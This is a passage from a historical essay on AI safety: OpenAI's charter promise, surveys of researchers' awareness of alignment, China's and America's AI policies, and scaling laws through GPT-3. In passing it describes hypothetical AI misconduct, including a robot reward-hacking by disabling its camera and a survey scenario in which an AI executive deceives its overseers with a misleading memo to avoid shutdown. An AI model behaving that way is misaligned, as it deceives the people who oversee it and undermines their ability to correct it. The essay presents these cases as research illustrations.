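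OpenAI had a reason to interpret all this in its own favour. In the same document, it said it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It would therefore have to keep up with the leaders until it decided that one of them deserved its help.

### What became of the promise

According to a New Yorker report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands during the 2019 negotiations over Microsoft's investment. Keeping the clause was at the top, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing that June, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him.

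This is mainly Amodei's side of the story. Tech Brew attributes part of the account to his notes, and he later co-founded Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Even with the provision he described, OpenAI could have kept its promise to stop competing and to assist. Without merging, it could, for example, have halted its own project and lent its researchers to the other one. But Microsoft had invested in OpenAI's technology and would have had good reason to object.

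The clause survived OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the company accept a long list of conditions. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against the original restructuring plan, describes the promise as still binding. That seems overstated, because a court would struggle to enforce a promise with such loosely defined conditions.

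In April 2026 Altman published a new set of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), that doesn't include the promise. He wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". A company can do this and then go back to competing. Altman also promised to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles changed, but he didn't mention the clause. OpenAI had not formally withdrawn it, and the Charter on its website still contained it in August 2026.

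OpenAI doesn't appear ever to have invoked the clause. The nearest thing to it was an idea Altman described to employees in October 2026, one of three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. In September OpenAI had said it was working with Anthropic and Google on safety (Yildirim 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*), but all three companies went on building their own models. In November Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on superintelligence that every leading laboratory would accept, so that cautious ones would not fall behind (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), whereas in 2018 OpenAI had promised to stop even if nobody else did.

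## How many researchers knew of alignment, 2016 to 2025

By 2018 the leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI had publicly promised to take care over safety. Thousands of other people were writing machine learning papers, and from 2016 several teams surveyed or interviewed them about the risk. Some teams asked whether people had heard of AI safety or alignment. Others explained the argument first and then asked whether it pointed to a real problem, so people could say yes even if they had never heard it before.

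### Alignment becomes a machine learning problem

In June 2016 six researchers, most of them at Google or OpenAI, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One was Dario Amodei, who had complained five years earlier that the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were too vague. *Concrete Problems* described five problems that engineers could study in experiments, and illustrated them with a robot that cleans an office.

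- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster, and nothing in its goal mentions vases.
- **Reward hacking.** A robot that earns reward when it sees no mess can turn off its own camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** People don't have time to check everything the robot does, so it has to learn what they want from occasional feedback.
- **Safe exploration.** The robot needs to try new ways of mopping, but it shouldn't try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
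- **Distributional shift.** Habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Wiener and Russell had already described badly chosen goals like those in the first two examples, but a graduate student could now build a small simulated robot, measure how often it went wrong and publish the result. Amodei and his co-authors also wrote that people could discuss such accidents usefully without bringing in extreme scenarios. This approach made the subject respectable, but it also let people work on "AI safety" for years without coming across the argument that a machine might resist being switched off.

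ICML, one of the two main machine learning conferences, hosted a workshop on reliable machine learning that same month. The other, NIPS (now NeurIPS), hosted one called "Aligned Artificial Intelligence" in 2017. By then DeepMind and OpenAI had set up safety teams, and Amodei led OpenAI's. That year the two teams jointly taught a simulated figure to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the clip from each pair that looked more like a backflip. A program learned to predict these choices, and the teams trained the figure to move in ways that the program scored highly. The training took about 900 comparisons. OpenAI later used the same method to train ChatGPT.

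A few donors and companies funded this work. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* warned that the grants supporting FHI and the Future of Life Institute's researchers would end in 2018, which might create a "funding cliff". It also said that companies had not publicly committed to enlarging their safety teams. FHI avoided a shortfall because Open Philanthropy gave it a large donation that year.

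DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* reports a Georgetown University count of AI safety papers, which rose from about 1,800 a year in 2017 to over 7,000 in 2022. Safety made up only 2 percent of AI research over that period. The count also covered subjects such as robustness and fairness, so papers about losing control of AI were a smaller share.

### The people trying to build AGI

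In the early 2010s, people who were trying to build AGI were more likely than other researchers to know the argument that it might be dangerous. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, examined whether they were working on safety. He searched papers, conference proceedings, websites and press articles for every active AGI project. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which he directs, he found 45 projects in 30 countries, and most were not active on safety. University projects mostly aimed to advance knowledge and did little about safety. Company projects were more likely to work on safety and to say they aimed to benefit humanity.

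Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the survey three years later in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* and found 72 active projects. They also searched more widely and found projects that Baum had missed, which raised the 2017 total to 70. They counted a project as engaged if its members tried to make their AGI safe or said that they supported other people's safety work. Most projects did not meet even this low standard, and a few openly dismissed the concern.

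Fitzgerald and colleagues used only published material, so they would have counted a team that worried in private as not engaged. Counting projects also gives a start-up with a few staff the same weight as DeepMind, although the largest projects had over 100 times as many people as the smallest. DeepMind and OpenAI, the two laboratories that did most to start the race, were both among the four largest. Both had safety teams, although it was unusual for an AGI project to work on the danger at all.

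### Russell's argument in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first large survey of machine learning researchers that covered alignment. The survey was emailed to 1,634 people who had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015, and 352 (21 percent) replied. It closed on 28 June 2016, a week after *Concrete Problems* came out, so that paper could have influenced few of the respondents.

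Respondents read an extract from Stuart Russell's 2014 essay on machines with badly specified goals, then said whether it pointed at an important problem:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 11% |
| No, not an important problem | 19% |
| Yes, a moderately important problem | 31% |
| Yes, an important problem | 34% |
| Yes, among the most important problems in the field | 5% |

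Seventy percent of respondents thought the problem was at least moderately important. But 63 percent thought working on it at that time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8 percent thought it was more valuable. The 70 and 63 percent add up to 133, so at least 33 percent of respondents held both views.

These views are compatible if the danger is real but distant. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. Half the respondents also thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong. Andrew Ng had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and many of his colleagues seem to have held a milder version of his view.

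Forty-eight percent of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks. AI Impacts, a research group that helped run the survey, had wondered whether researchers' concern came from a "loud minority", and took this result as confirmation that support was widespread. But the survey's definition of safety research included making algorithms easier to interpret and studying how to spread the benefits of AI, which people can support without worrying about extinction.

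These answers don't show how many researchers had come across Russell's argument before. The closest question was how much they had thought about when machines would reach this level. A third had thought about it little or very little, and 39 percent had thought about it a lot or a great deal. But someone can think a great deal about timing without considering whether people could control such machines.

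### Familiarity with AI safety in 2019

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked researchers directly how familiar they were with AI safety research. In September and October 2019 they contacted 3,030 researchers, nearly all of whom had published at the same two conferences, and 524 (17 percent) completed at least part of the survey. The scale ran from 0, for someone hearing of AI safety research for the first time, to 4, for someone who had worked on it. Three percent said they were not familiar at all, and 15 percent said they were very familiar.

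Before answering, respondents had read that AI safety research aims to make systems "more robust, more trustworthy", and better at doing what their operators intend. The examples included making algorithms interpretable and helping systems cope with unusual inputs, both already popular research topics. A specialist in either topic could truthfully choose 4 without having read Bostrom or Omohundro.

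Zhang and colleagues found that 68 percent of the researchers they surveyed wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, up from what they reported as 47 percent in 2016. They warned that part of the increase might come from their change to the definition of AI safety. Theirs left out the 2016 version's mention of "long-term existential risks", which may have made it less controversial.

Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents how important it was for companies and governments to manage various issues over the next ten years. Researchers gave less importance than the American public did to keeping AI "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". They gave their lowest rating, 1.8 out of 3, to reducing the risks from competition between the United States and China over AI, while the public gave it 2.5. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the question's wording lowered the researchers'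 rating, since a researcher might think the risk was real but doubt that companies and governments could do much about it. Even so, few of the researchers whose work made an AI race possible seem to have considered it urgent in 2019.

### Ninety-seven conversations

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 researchers in February and March 2022. Gates found 92 of them through lists of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five through recommendations. Seventy-six percent had heard of AI safety, but only 41 percent of AI alignment. Computer vision researchers were the least likely to have heard of AI safety, although AlexNet's success in their field had set off the boom in deep learning.

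Gates then explained the argument with the example of an AI chief executive whose owner tells it to maximise profit. The AI notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. It needs human approval for its actions, so it writes a memo that leaves out the awkward facts.

Fifty-five of the 97 agreed at some point that such machines would have a dangerous incentive to avoid being shut down. Those who disagreed mostly said that designers wouldn't give a machine a goal like that, or that people would supervise it. Yann LeCun had said much the same to Russell.

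Fifty-five people also agreed at some point that highly intelligent systems would not do exactly what their designers intended, and that this was dangerous. Thirty of them had never heard of AI alignment. Just over half of the people who didn't know the term agreed, compared with nearly two-thirds of those who knew it. Knowing the term made less difference than one might expect, and many people found the argument convincing the first time they heard it.

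Far fewer acted on it. Gates wrote to most of the interviewees again about five months later, and 82 replied. Half said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 12 had done anything new in their work as a result. None of those 12 had told Gates they might be interested in alignment research. People who weren't interested often said they had other priorities, or that the problem wasn't theirs to solve. Many assumed companies, governments or society would deal with it.

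The totals are approximate because Gates and an assistant had to decide which remarks counted as agreement, and some people changed their minds while talking. People may also have agreed more readily with a friendly interviewer than they would have on an anonymous form.

### After ChatGPT

In October 2023, almost a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the 2016 questions on a much larger scale (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They invited researchers who had published in six leading venues and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent. Fifty-four percent called Russell's problem "very important" or among the most important in the field, up from 39 percent in 2016. The share who thought it harder than other problems in AI rose from 33 to 57 percent.

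The warnings, the safety teams and ChatGPT had persuaded more researchers that alignment mattered, but respondents still did not generally think working on it was more valuable than working on other problems.

Researchers' estimates of the danger were high for people with that attitude. They gave a median probability of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Yet 55 percent of those asked thought that concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Some of them may have been thinking of scenarios from films like The Terminator rather than Russell's arguments.

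### What Field measured

Only one of these surveys measured familiarity with the particular ideas behind the argument. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies, a response rate of about 10 percent. Respondents chose between "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" and "know it well". Field reported the results for four safety concepts:

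| Concept | Never or only heard of it | Know a fair amount or know it well |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

In Field's survey, 21 percent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and another 16 percent knew a little about it. The remaining 63 percent includes people who had heard the term but knew nothing more, so more than 37 percent had heard of it. The abstract mistakenly states that only 21 percent had, and Field makes the same mistake with the 8 percent figure for coherent extrapolated volition.

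Most respondents knew little or nothing about the term "instrumental convergence", but half agreed with the idea behind it, that a drive for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

Field suggests that researchers may be sceptical mainly because they don't know the alignment literature. Some of the figures support this. Among people who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about alignment.

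Field tested whether reading a short text about AI changed respondents' views. Each respondent read one of four texts chosen at random, including an extract from Russell and an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention the danger. Their views moved slightly towards concern, but the effects were too small to distinguish from chance, and Russell's extract did not clearly do better than the news article. If scepticism came mainly from never having heard the argument, Russell's extract should have changed more minds. But a few minutes' reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached that stage.

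### Why "AI safety" scores higher than "alignment"

The headline results are easier to compare next to the wording that produced them:

| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 | Russell's argument, after reading an extract | 70% at least moderately important |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 of 3,030 | Familiarity with AI safety research, after a broad definition | 3% not at all familiar, 15% very familiar |
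| Gates, 2022 | 97 interviewees | Whether they had heard of each term | 76% AI safety, 41% AI alignment |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 of 18,459 | Russell's argument, after reading a summary | 54% very important or among the most important |
| Field, 2025 | 111 of 1,090 | Familiarity with each concept | 67% knew at least a little about the alignment problem |

In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, 3 percent of respondents said they were not familiar at all with AI safety, but in 2022, 24 percent of Gates's interviewees had not heard of it. The difference is more likely due to how the questions were asked than to a fall in awareness. Zhang and colleagues first defined AI safety in terms that included making AI robust or trustworthy, and few machine learning researchers would say they had never come across attempts to do that. Gates asked interviewees whether they knew the term and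 what it meant to them.

Because "safety" is an everyday word, someone who works on self-driving cars or medical software can guess roughly what "AI safety" means and feel that they have heard of it. "Alignment" had its special meaning only from about 2014, and mostly among people worried about advanced AI, so knowing the term is a better test of whether someone had met their ideas. The test is imperfect, because a person may know the argument from Bostrom's book without knowing the word.

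Familiarity with alignment seems to have risen after ChatGPT. In 2022, only 41 percent of Gates's interviewees had heard of it, while in Field's later survey 67 percent of respondents knew at least a little about it. Field's sample included fellows of a Cambridge AI safety programme, but they do not explain the difference, since the figure for academics alone was 70 percent. The survey's low response rate might explain it.

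### Who chose to reply

Between 79 and 90 percent of the people invited to each of the four surveys did not answer. If people who know about alignment are more willing to answer a survey about it, the results will overstate how well informed the field is.

Suppose that 30 percent of researchers know the argument and that they are twice as likely as everyone else to answer a survey. For every 100 people invited, 30 know it and 70 don't, so replies from the two groups would come in a ratio of 60 to 70, and the survey would find that 46 percent know the argument. If people who knew at least a little about instrumental convergence were also twice as likely to answer Field's survey, the true share would be about 23 percent, rather than the 37 percent the survey found.

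Nobody knows how large this effect was. Grace and colleagues tried to limit it in 2016 by leaving the subject out of their invitation and offering a reward, and in 2023 they again described the survey vaguely and offered $50. They also checked a sample of people who had ignored the 2016 invitation, who had been in the field longer on average than those who replied (11.1 years against 8.6) and had more citations, so the results underrepresent senior researchers. The 2019 respondents were also less cited than the people who didn't reply, and more likely to be students. These checks don't show whether the two groups held different opinions about AI risk.

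Surveys can also exaggerate how much knowledge changes opinion. In 2023, respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought little about the subject. Grace and colleagues point out that people may think about a danger because it already worries them.

A more dramatic comparison in the same paper is probably wrong. The paper reports that 71 percent of respondents who had thought a lot about the subject saw more than a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought little about it. But only 38 percent of all respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. For all three figures to be right, almost none of the roughly 970 respondents in neither group could have put it that high.

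### What this implies for the early 2010s

Nobody surveyed researchers' familiarity with alignment between 2009 and 2013, so the later figures can only help set a rough upper limit on how many knew of it then. Almost none knew the word "alignment" in this sense, because hardly anyone used it that way.

The idea of instrumental convergence appeared in Omohundro's 2008 paper and in Russell and Norvig's textbook. In Field's survey, 30 percent of academics knew at least a little about it. By then, they had had years to learn of it through Bostrom's book, the 2015 open letter, the safety teams' papers and the publicity after ChatGPT. The share was almost certainly lower before any of these appeared. Some researchers may have known the idea under another name, so 30 percent is not a strict maximum, but the people who chose to answer the survey were probably better informed than average.

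Alexander Kruel's interviews suggest the same. In the two rounds with the clearest evidence, four AGI developers knew Omohundro's argument or something close to it, but only one of the other ten people seemed to know it. A reasonable guess is that about one mainstream researcher in ten could have explained the argument in 2011, though the evidence is thin enough that the true figure could easily have been one in twenty or one in five.

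The later surveys also sampled mostly different people. Half the respondents in 2016 had been in the field for six years or less. Gates's interviewees had a median age of about 30, so the typical interviewee was an undergraduate in 2011. Their answers therefore can't show what any particular professor or company founder knew when DeepMind was hiring its first researchers.

They are more useful for judging whether ignorance explains why so few people worked on the problem. In 2016 most researchers who had just read Russell's argument thought it pointed to something important, so many researchers in 2011 might have agreed if someone had explained it to them. However, machines were weaker in 2011 and AGI seemed further away. Agreement also seldom changed what people did. Even if every machine learning researcher had known the argument in 2011, most would probably have kept doing the same work.

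## Governments and computing power enter the competition, 2016 to 2021

From 2016, governments began to treat AI as a field in which they had to beat one another. Researchers at OpenAI found that they could improve a language model predictably by using more computing power, which gave a large advantage to whoever could pay for it.

### AlphaGo and China's plan

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. Most AI researchers had expected this to take at least another decade, according to *Inside big tech’s quest for human-level A.I.* (Kahn, 2020).

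Go has far too many positions for a computer to search them all, so AlphaGo narrowed the search with two neural networks. One had learned which moves were worth considering, first from human games and then by playing against itself. The other estimated the chance of winning from a given position. The program explored promising sequences of moves, scored the positions they led to, and chose the move that led to the best results. Unlike AlexNet, AlphaGo planned ahead, though only within the game.

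In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), it calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and says China should build a "first-mover advantage". The plan had three stages:

| Year | Aim | Target output of the core AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan ($22.5 billion) |
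| 2025 | Lead the world in some areas of AI | Over 400 billion yuan ($60.3 billion) |
| 2030 | Be the world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan ($150.8 billion) |

One market research firm expected the industry to produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017, so meeting the first target would require it to grow tenfold in three years.

### Was AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment"?

Many writers trace the plan to AlphaGo. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls Lee Sedol's defeat China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Kai-Fu Lee, a prominent investor in Chinese AI companies, instead uses the term for AlphaGo's victory over the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017.

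The second version doesn't fit the dates. The State Council finished its plan on 8 July, less than two months after Ke Jie lost, and the government had already made "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" a national megaproject in February.

The first version has better support. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a study written at FHI, Jeffrey Ding (2018) traces it to two professors who had advised on the plan and told the New York Times that AlphaGo had made officials rethink their approach to AI. Ding also notes that Baidu searches for "artificial intelligence" rose more after Lee Sedol's defeat than at any other time in 2016. Chinese military thinkers held a workshop that April on what the match meant for command and decision-making. When AlphaGo came to China the next year to play Ke Jie, the government stopped news outlets from covering the match, perhaps to protect national pride.

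But Chinese officials were promoting AI before any of this. In 2015 they made it the eleventh item in the "Internet Plus" policy, according to Geopolitechs. China's armed forces had increased their investment in AI after the US Department of Defense announced its "Third Offset" strategy in 2014, which aimed to keep America ahead through new technology. An article in a Chinese science magazine, *弱人工智能+”时代来了* (2016), reported within weeks of Lee Sedol's defeat that the state planning commission was hurrying to finish a three-year AI plan. The match could have added to the hurry but probably came too late to have prompted the plan.

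The list of megaprojects also fits poorly with the Sputnik story. The government announced 15 of them in July 2016, four months after the AlphaGo match, but didn't add AI until seven months later. If the match had shocked officials as Sputnik shocked Washington, they would probably have included AI from the start.

AlphaGo probably helped to raise AI's priority in China, which was already investing in it. Ding doubts that China's AI planning began in 2017, but he still calls the match "a watershed moment" in Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race*. He thinks the main immediate motive was economic growth. Rogier Creemers, one of the translators of China's 2017 AI plan, saw it as a product of central planning, with a long list of wishes and little on how to achieve them. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), his co-authors point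 to the science ministry, which was losing influence and tied AI to nearly every other programme it ran. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) points out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

American policy may have influenced the plan too. In October 2016 the Obama White House published its first report on AI, and Baidu searches for the subject jumped again. Some analysts found similarities between the American reports and the Chinese plan, and thought the Chinese drafters had studied the reports closely.

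### Moscow and Washington

On 1 September 2017, six weeks after China published its plan, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever became the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world". He also said that AI brought threats that were hard to predict and that he didn't want anyone to have a monopoly on it, but the remark about ruling the world got most of the attention. Elon Musk, who was still at OpenAI, replied on Twitter that competition between nations for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.

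American fears of losing an AI race to China also date from 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. News coverage encouraged these fears, including Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017). That November, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, urged the US government to answer China's plan with a strategy of its own.

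Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence the following year, with Schmidt as chairman and Work as vice-chairman. Other members came from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which all stood to gain from more government spending on AI. Microsoft's representative was Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the AAAI panel in 2009.

The commissioners delivered their final report in March 2021. They wrote that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and asked the government to raise its spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. They wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. They also recommended watching for advances towards more general AI and making sure such systems stayed aligned with American goals and values, but this was a small part of a report of more than 700 pages.

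Ding's figures suggest that the alarm of 2017 was exaggerated. He combined measures of chips, data, research and business into an index of each country's share of the world's AI capability, on which China scored 17 and the United States 33. The index is rough, since it uses the number of mobile phone users as a proxy for data and gives the four factors equal weight. But China would match the United States only if data counted for more than four times as much as each of the other factors. The widest gap was in hardware, where China had 4 percent of the world semiconductor market and the United States had 50 percent.

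Chinese officials worried about an AI arms race while taking part in one. *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (Allen, 2019), based on four trips to China in 2018, reports that a government think tank had called for countries to avoid AI arms races. One military scholar told Allen he would support something like arms control, but that AI was cheap, spread easily and was hard to monitor. Shulman and Armstrong had raised similar difficulties in 2011. Meanwhile, an executive at a large Chinese defence company predicted that "there will be no people fighting" on future battlefields, and China was already exporting armed drones. Allen observed that countries have often lamented arms races while pursuing them, and he didn't take China's actions as proof that its officials were insincere.

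### What governments said about losing control

In October 2016, the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which described the intelligence explosion and the fear that it could leave humans "extinct at worst". The White House agreed with most experts in industry that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It thought the best preparation was to address the safety problems of existing systems and fund some research on later ones.

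The government's research plan, released at the same time, went into more detail. It proposed research on AI that rewrites its own software, including ways to confine such a system during testing, have it learn people's values, and stop it from changing its goals. By the end of 2016, some American officials could explain the argument and thought it deserved research. President Obama took it less seriously. He joked in an interview with Wired that autumn that "you just have to have somebody close to the power cord", though I. J. Good had explained in 1970 why unplugging a machine might not work.

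China's State Council was vaguer, promising "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI and safety assessments by 2025. It wanted officials to concentrate on jobs in the near term and on "social ethics" in the long term. It came closest to addressing machines escaping control when it promised to study international problems "such as robot alienation", a phrase it did not explain.

Some of the people behind the policy had at least heard the warnings. The computer scientist Pan Yunhe was a leading advocate of "AI 2.0". His journal article *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016), which helped make the case for it, quoted Stephen Hawking's statement that AI could end the human race. Pan had found the statement in news reports and did not discuss the reasoning behind it. He thought machines were unlikely to surpass people in general intelligence within 60 years. The drafters of China's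 plan may have studied the American reports, which gave a fuller account of the danger.

Chinese researchers had little contact with the Western groups that worked on AI risk. Ding found that only one of the more than 150 people at the 2017 Asilomar conference, Andrew Ng of Baidu, worked for a Chinese institution. Ng thought evil AI was too distant to worry about. The Future of Life Institute's safety programme funded 37 researchers, none of whom worked in China. But by November 2017 researchers at the Chinese internet company Tencent and a government institute had published a book that discussed the Asilomar principles in detail and called for strong regulation.

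In July 2018 Fu Ying, a senior member of China's parliament, told a conference that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed about the "threat of the new technology to mankind". She may have meant something other than existential risk. The officials Allen met in private mostly feared that countries would go to war more readily if machines did the fighting, or that military AI would cause a conflict by accident.

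### How computing power improves a language model

In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published a simple formula for how much a language model improves as its developers use more computing power. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and researchers average this over many tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

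Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. When they had enough text and chose the best model size for the computing power available, the loss followed a power law:

*L* = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.050

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *C*₀ is a constant. Multiplying *C* by ten cuts the loss by about 11 percent, because 10^−0.05 is about 0.89.

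For example, a loss of 3.0 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 5 percent. With ten times the computing power, the loss falls 11 percent, to 2.67, and the probability rises to about 7 percent. Cutting the loss by another 11 percent takes another tenfold increase. Halving the loss would take about a million times (2^20) as much computing power.

That looks like a poor return. In the same month, Kahn quoted Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asking whether OpenAI's leaders had "never heard of the law of diminishing returns". The formula that Kaplan and his colleagues had just published was, in effect, such a law. OpenAI was betting that small falls in loss would bring large gains in what a model could do. The formula doesn't guarantee that, and few researchers outside OpenAI agreed with its approach. The psychologist Gary Marcus told Kahn there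 was no evidence that larger networks would suddenly acquire common sense.

### Why the formula favoured the rich

The return was small but predictable. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend ending at the largest scales they tested, though they knew it had to flatten eventually. A company could train small models cheaply, extend the trend line, and estimate the loss of a model that would cost far more. Investors in research seldom get such a forecast, but it was risky because nobody had tested the trend beyond that range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating a scaling law as a universal theorem.

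Kaplan and colleagues also found that a model's shape, such as how many layers it had, made little difference within reasonable limits, so a small team could not expect to make up for a lack of chips by rearranging the layers. If a developer had already spent $1 million on computing power, three further cuts of 11 percent would require runs costing $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion at the same prices. Better chips and algorithms reduce these costs, but richer competitors can use them too.

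The computing power used to train leading AI systems doubled roughly every two years until about 2010, according to figures reproduced by Burden et al. After about 2015 it doubled roughly every ten months, which is a tenfold increase in less than three years.

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any increase in computing power to train larger models. With ten times the computing power, developers would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use about 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this was a mistake. For the same tenfold increase, they recommended making the model and the amount of text each about 3.2 times as large.

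*Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) gives the computing power needed for training as roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing power can use fewer parameters and more tokens, or the reverse. DeepMind tested this trade-off with two models. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. The new one, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters but learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. It used a similar amount of computing power and beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

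Hoffmann and colleagues also used a formula in which extra computing power can reduce the loss only toward a minimum above zero, since even a perfect model couldn't always guess a writer's next word. Their correction helped developers get more from a given budget and made large collections of text more valuable, but a company with ten times the budget could still train a better model.

### GPT-2 and Microsoft's billion

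OpenAI was already trying to improve its models by making them larger before Kaplan and his colleagues published their formula. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could extend a few sentences into several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI released only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to produce disinformation. It then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen little evidence that anyone had misused the smaller ones.

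Several computer scientists accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University told Kahn that to raise money, OpenAI needed to "maintain the illusion" that something historic was happening. OpenAI denied manipulating the press. Its caution fit its earlier plans, since Sutskever had told Musk privately in 2016 that the company should share less as it got closer to building AI. But OpenAI had warned that people might misuse GPT-2, not that a machine would escape control. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, which gave people a reason to doubt the company's next warning.

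OpenAI also needed money, and Altman told Wired that the amount was "much more gigantic than I originally thought". DeepMind had reported $746 million in administrative expenses for 2018, including staff and computing. In March 2019, OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company that could raise money from investors, with any returns above the cap going to the non-profit.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July. OpenAI agreed to rent computing power only from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, so some of the money would return to Microsoft. Microsoft became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology, but any AGI would belong to the non-profit.

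Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, needed to catch up with Google. Microsoft's laboratories had produced nothing as famous as DeepMind's AlphaGo, and Kahn writes that DeepMind's success made Google's parent company look like the leader in AI generally, which helped it to hire researchers and perhaps to sell cloud services. Nadella's deal with Altman made OpenAI a much stronger rival to Google, but it also made OpenAI dependent on Microsoft's computers, even though the laboratory had been founded to keep AGI out of any one company's control.

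### GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. Its loss stayed close to the curve that Kaplan and his colleagues had drawn from much smaller models. By Hoffmann's later standard, GPT-3 was far too large for the 300 billion tokens it was trained on, so OpenAI could have made a better model with the same computing power.

Developers had usually retrained a language model for each new task. With GPT-3, a user could instead write a few examples, such as English words followed by their French translations, then add a new English word, and the model would often translate it correctly. Burden et al. list arithmetic, summaries, essays and poetry among the tasks it could do this way. They saw such models as the first to approach general-purpose AI, but also found them inconsistent at reasoning and not very useful for practical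 work. Marcus's doubts were still reasonable, but OpenAI had shown that one system could do many tasks it had not been specifically trained for.

OpenAI kept the model on its own servers and charged for access. That September, it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the underlying technology.

### Anthropic

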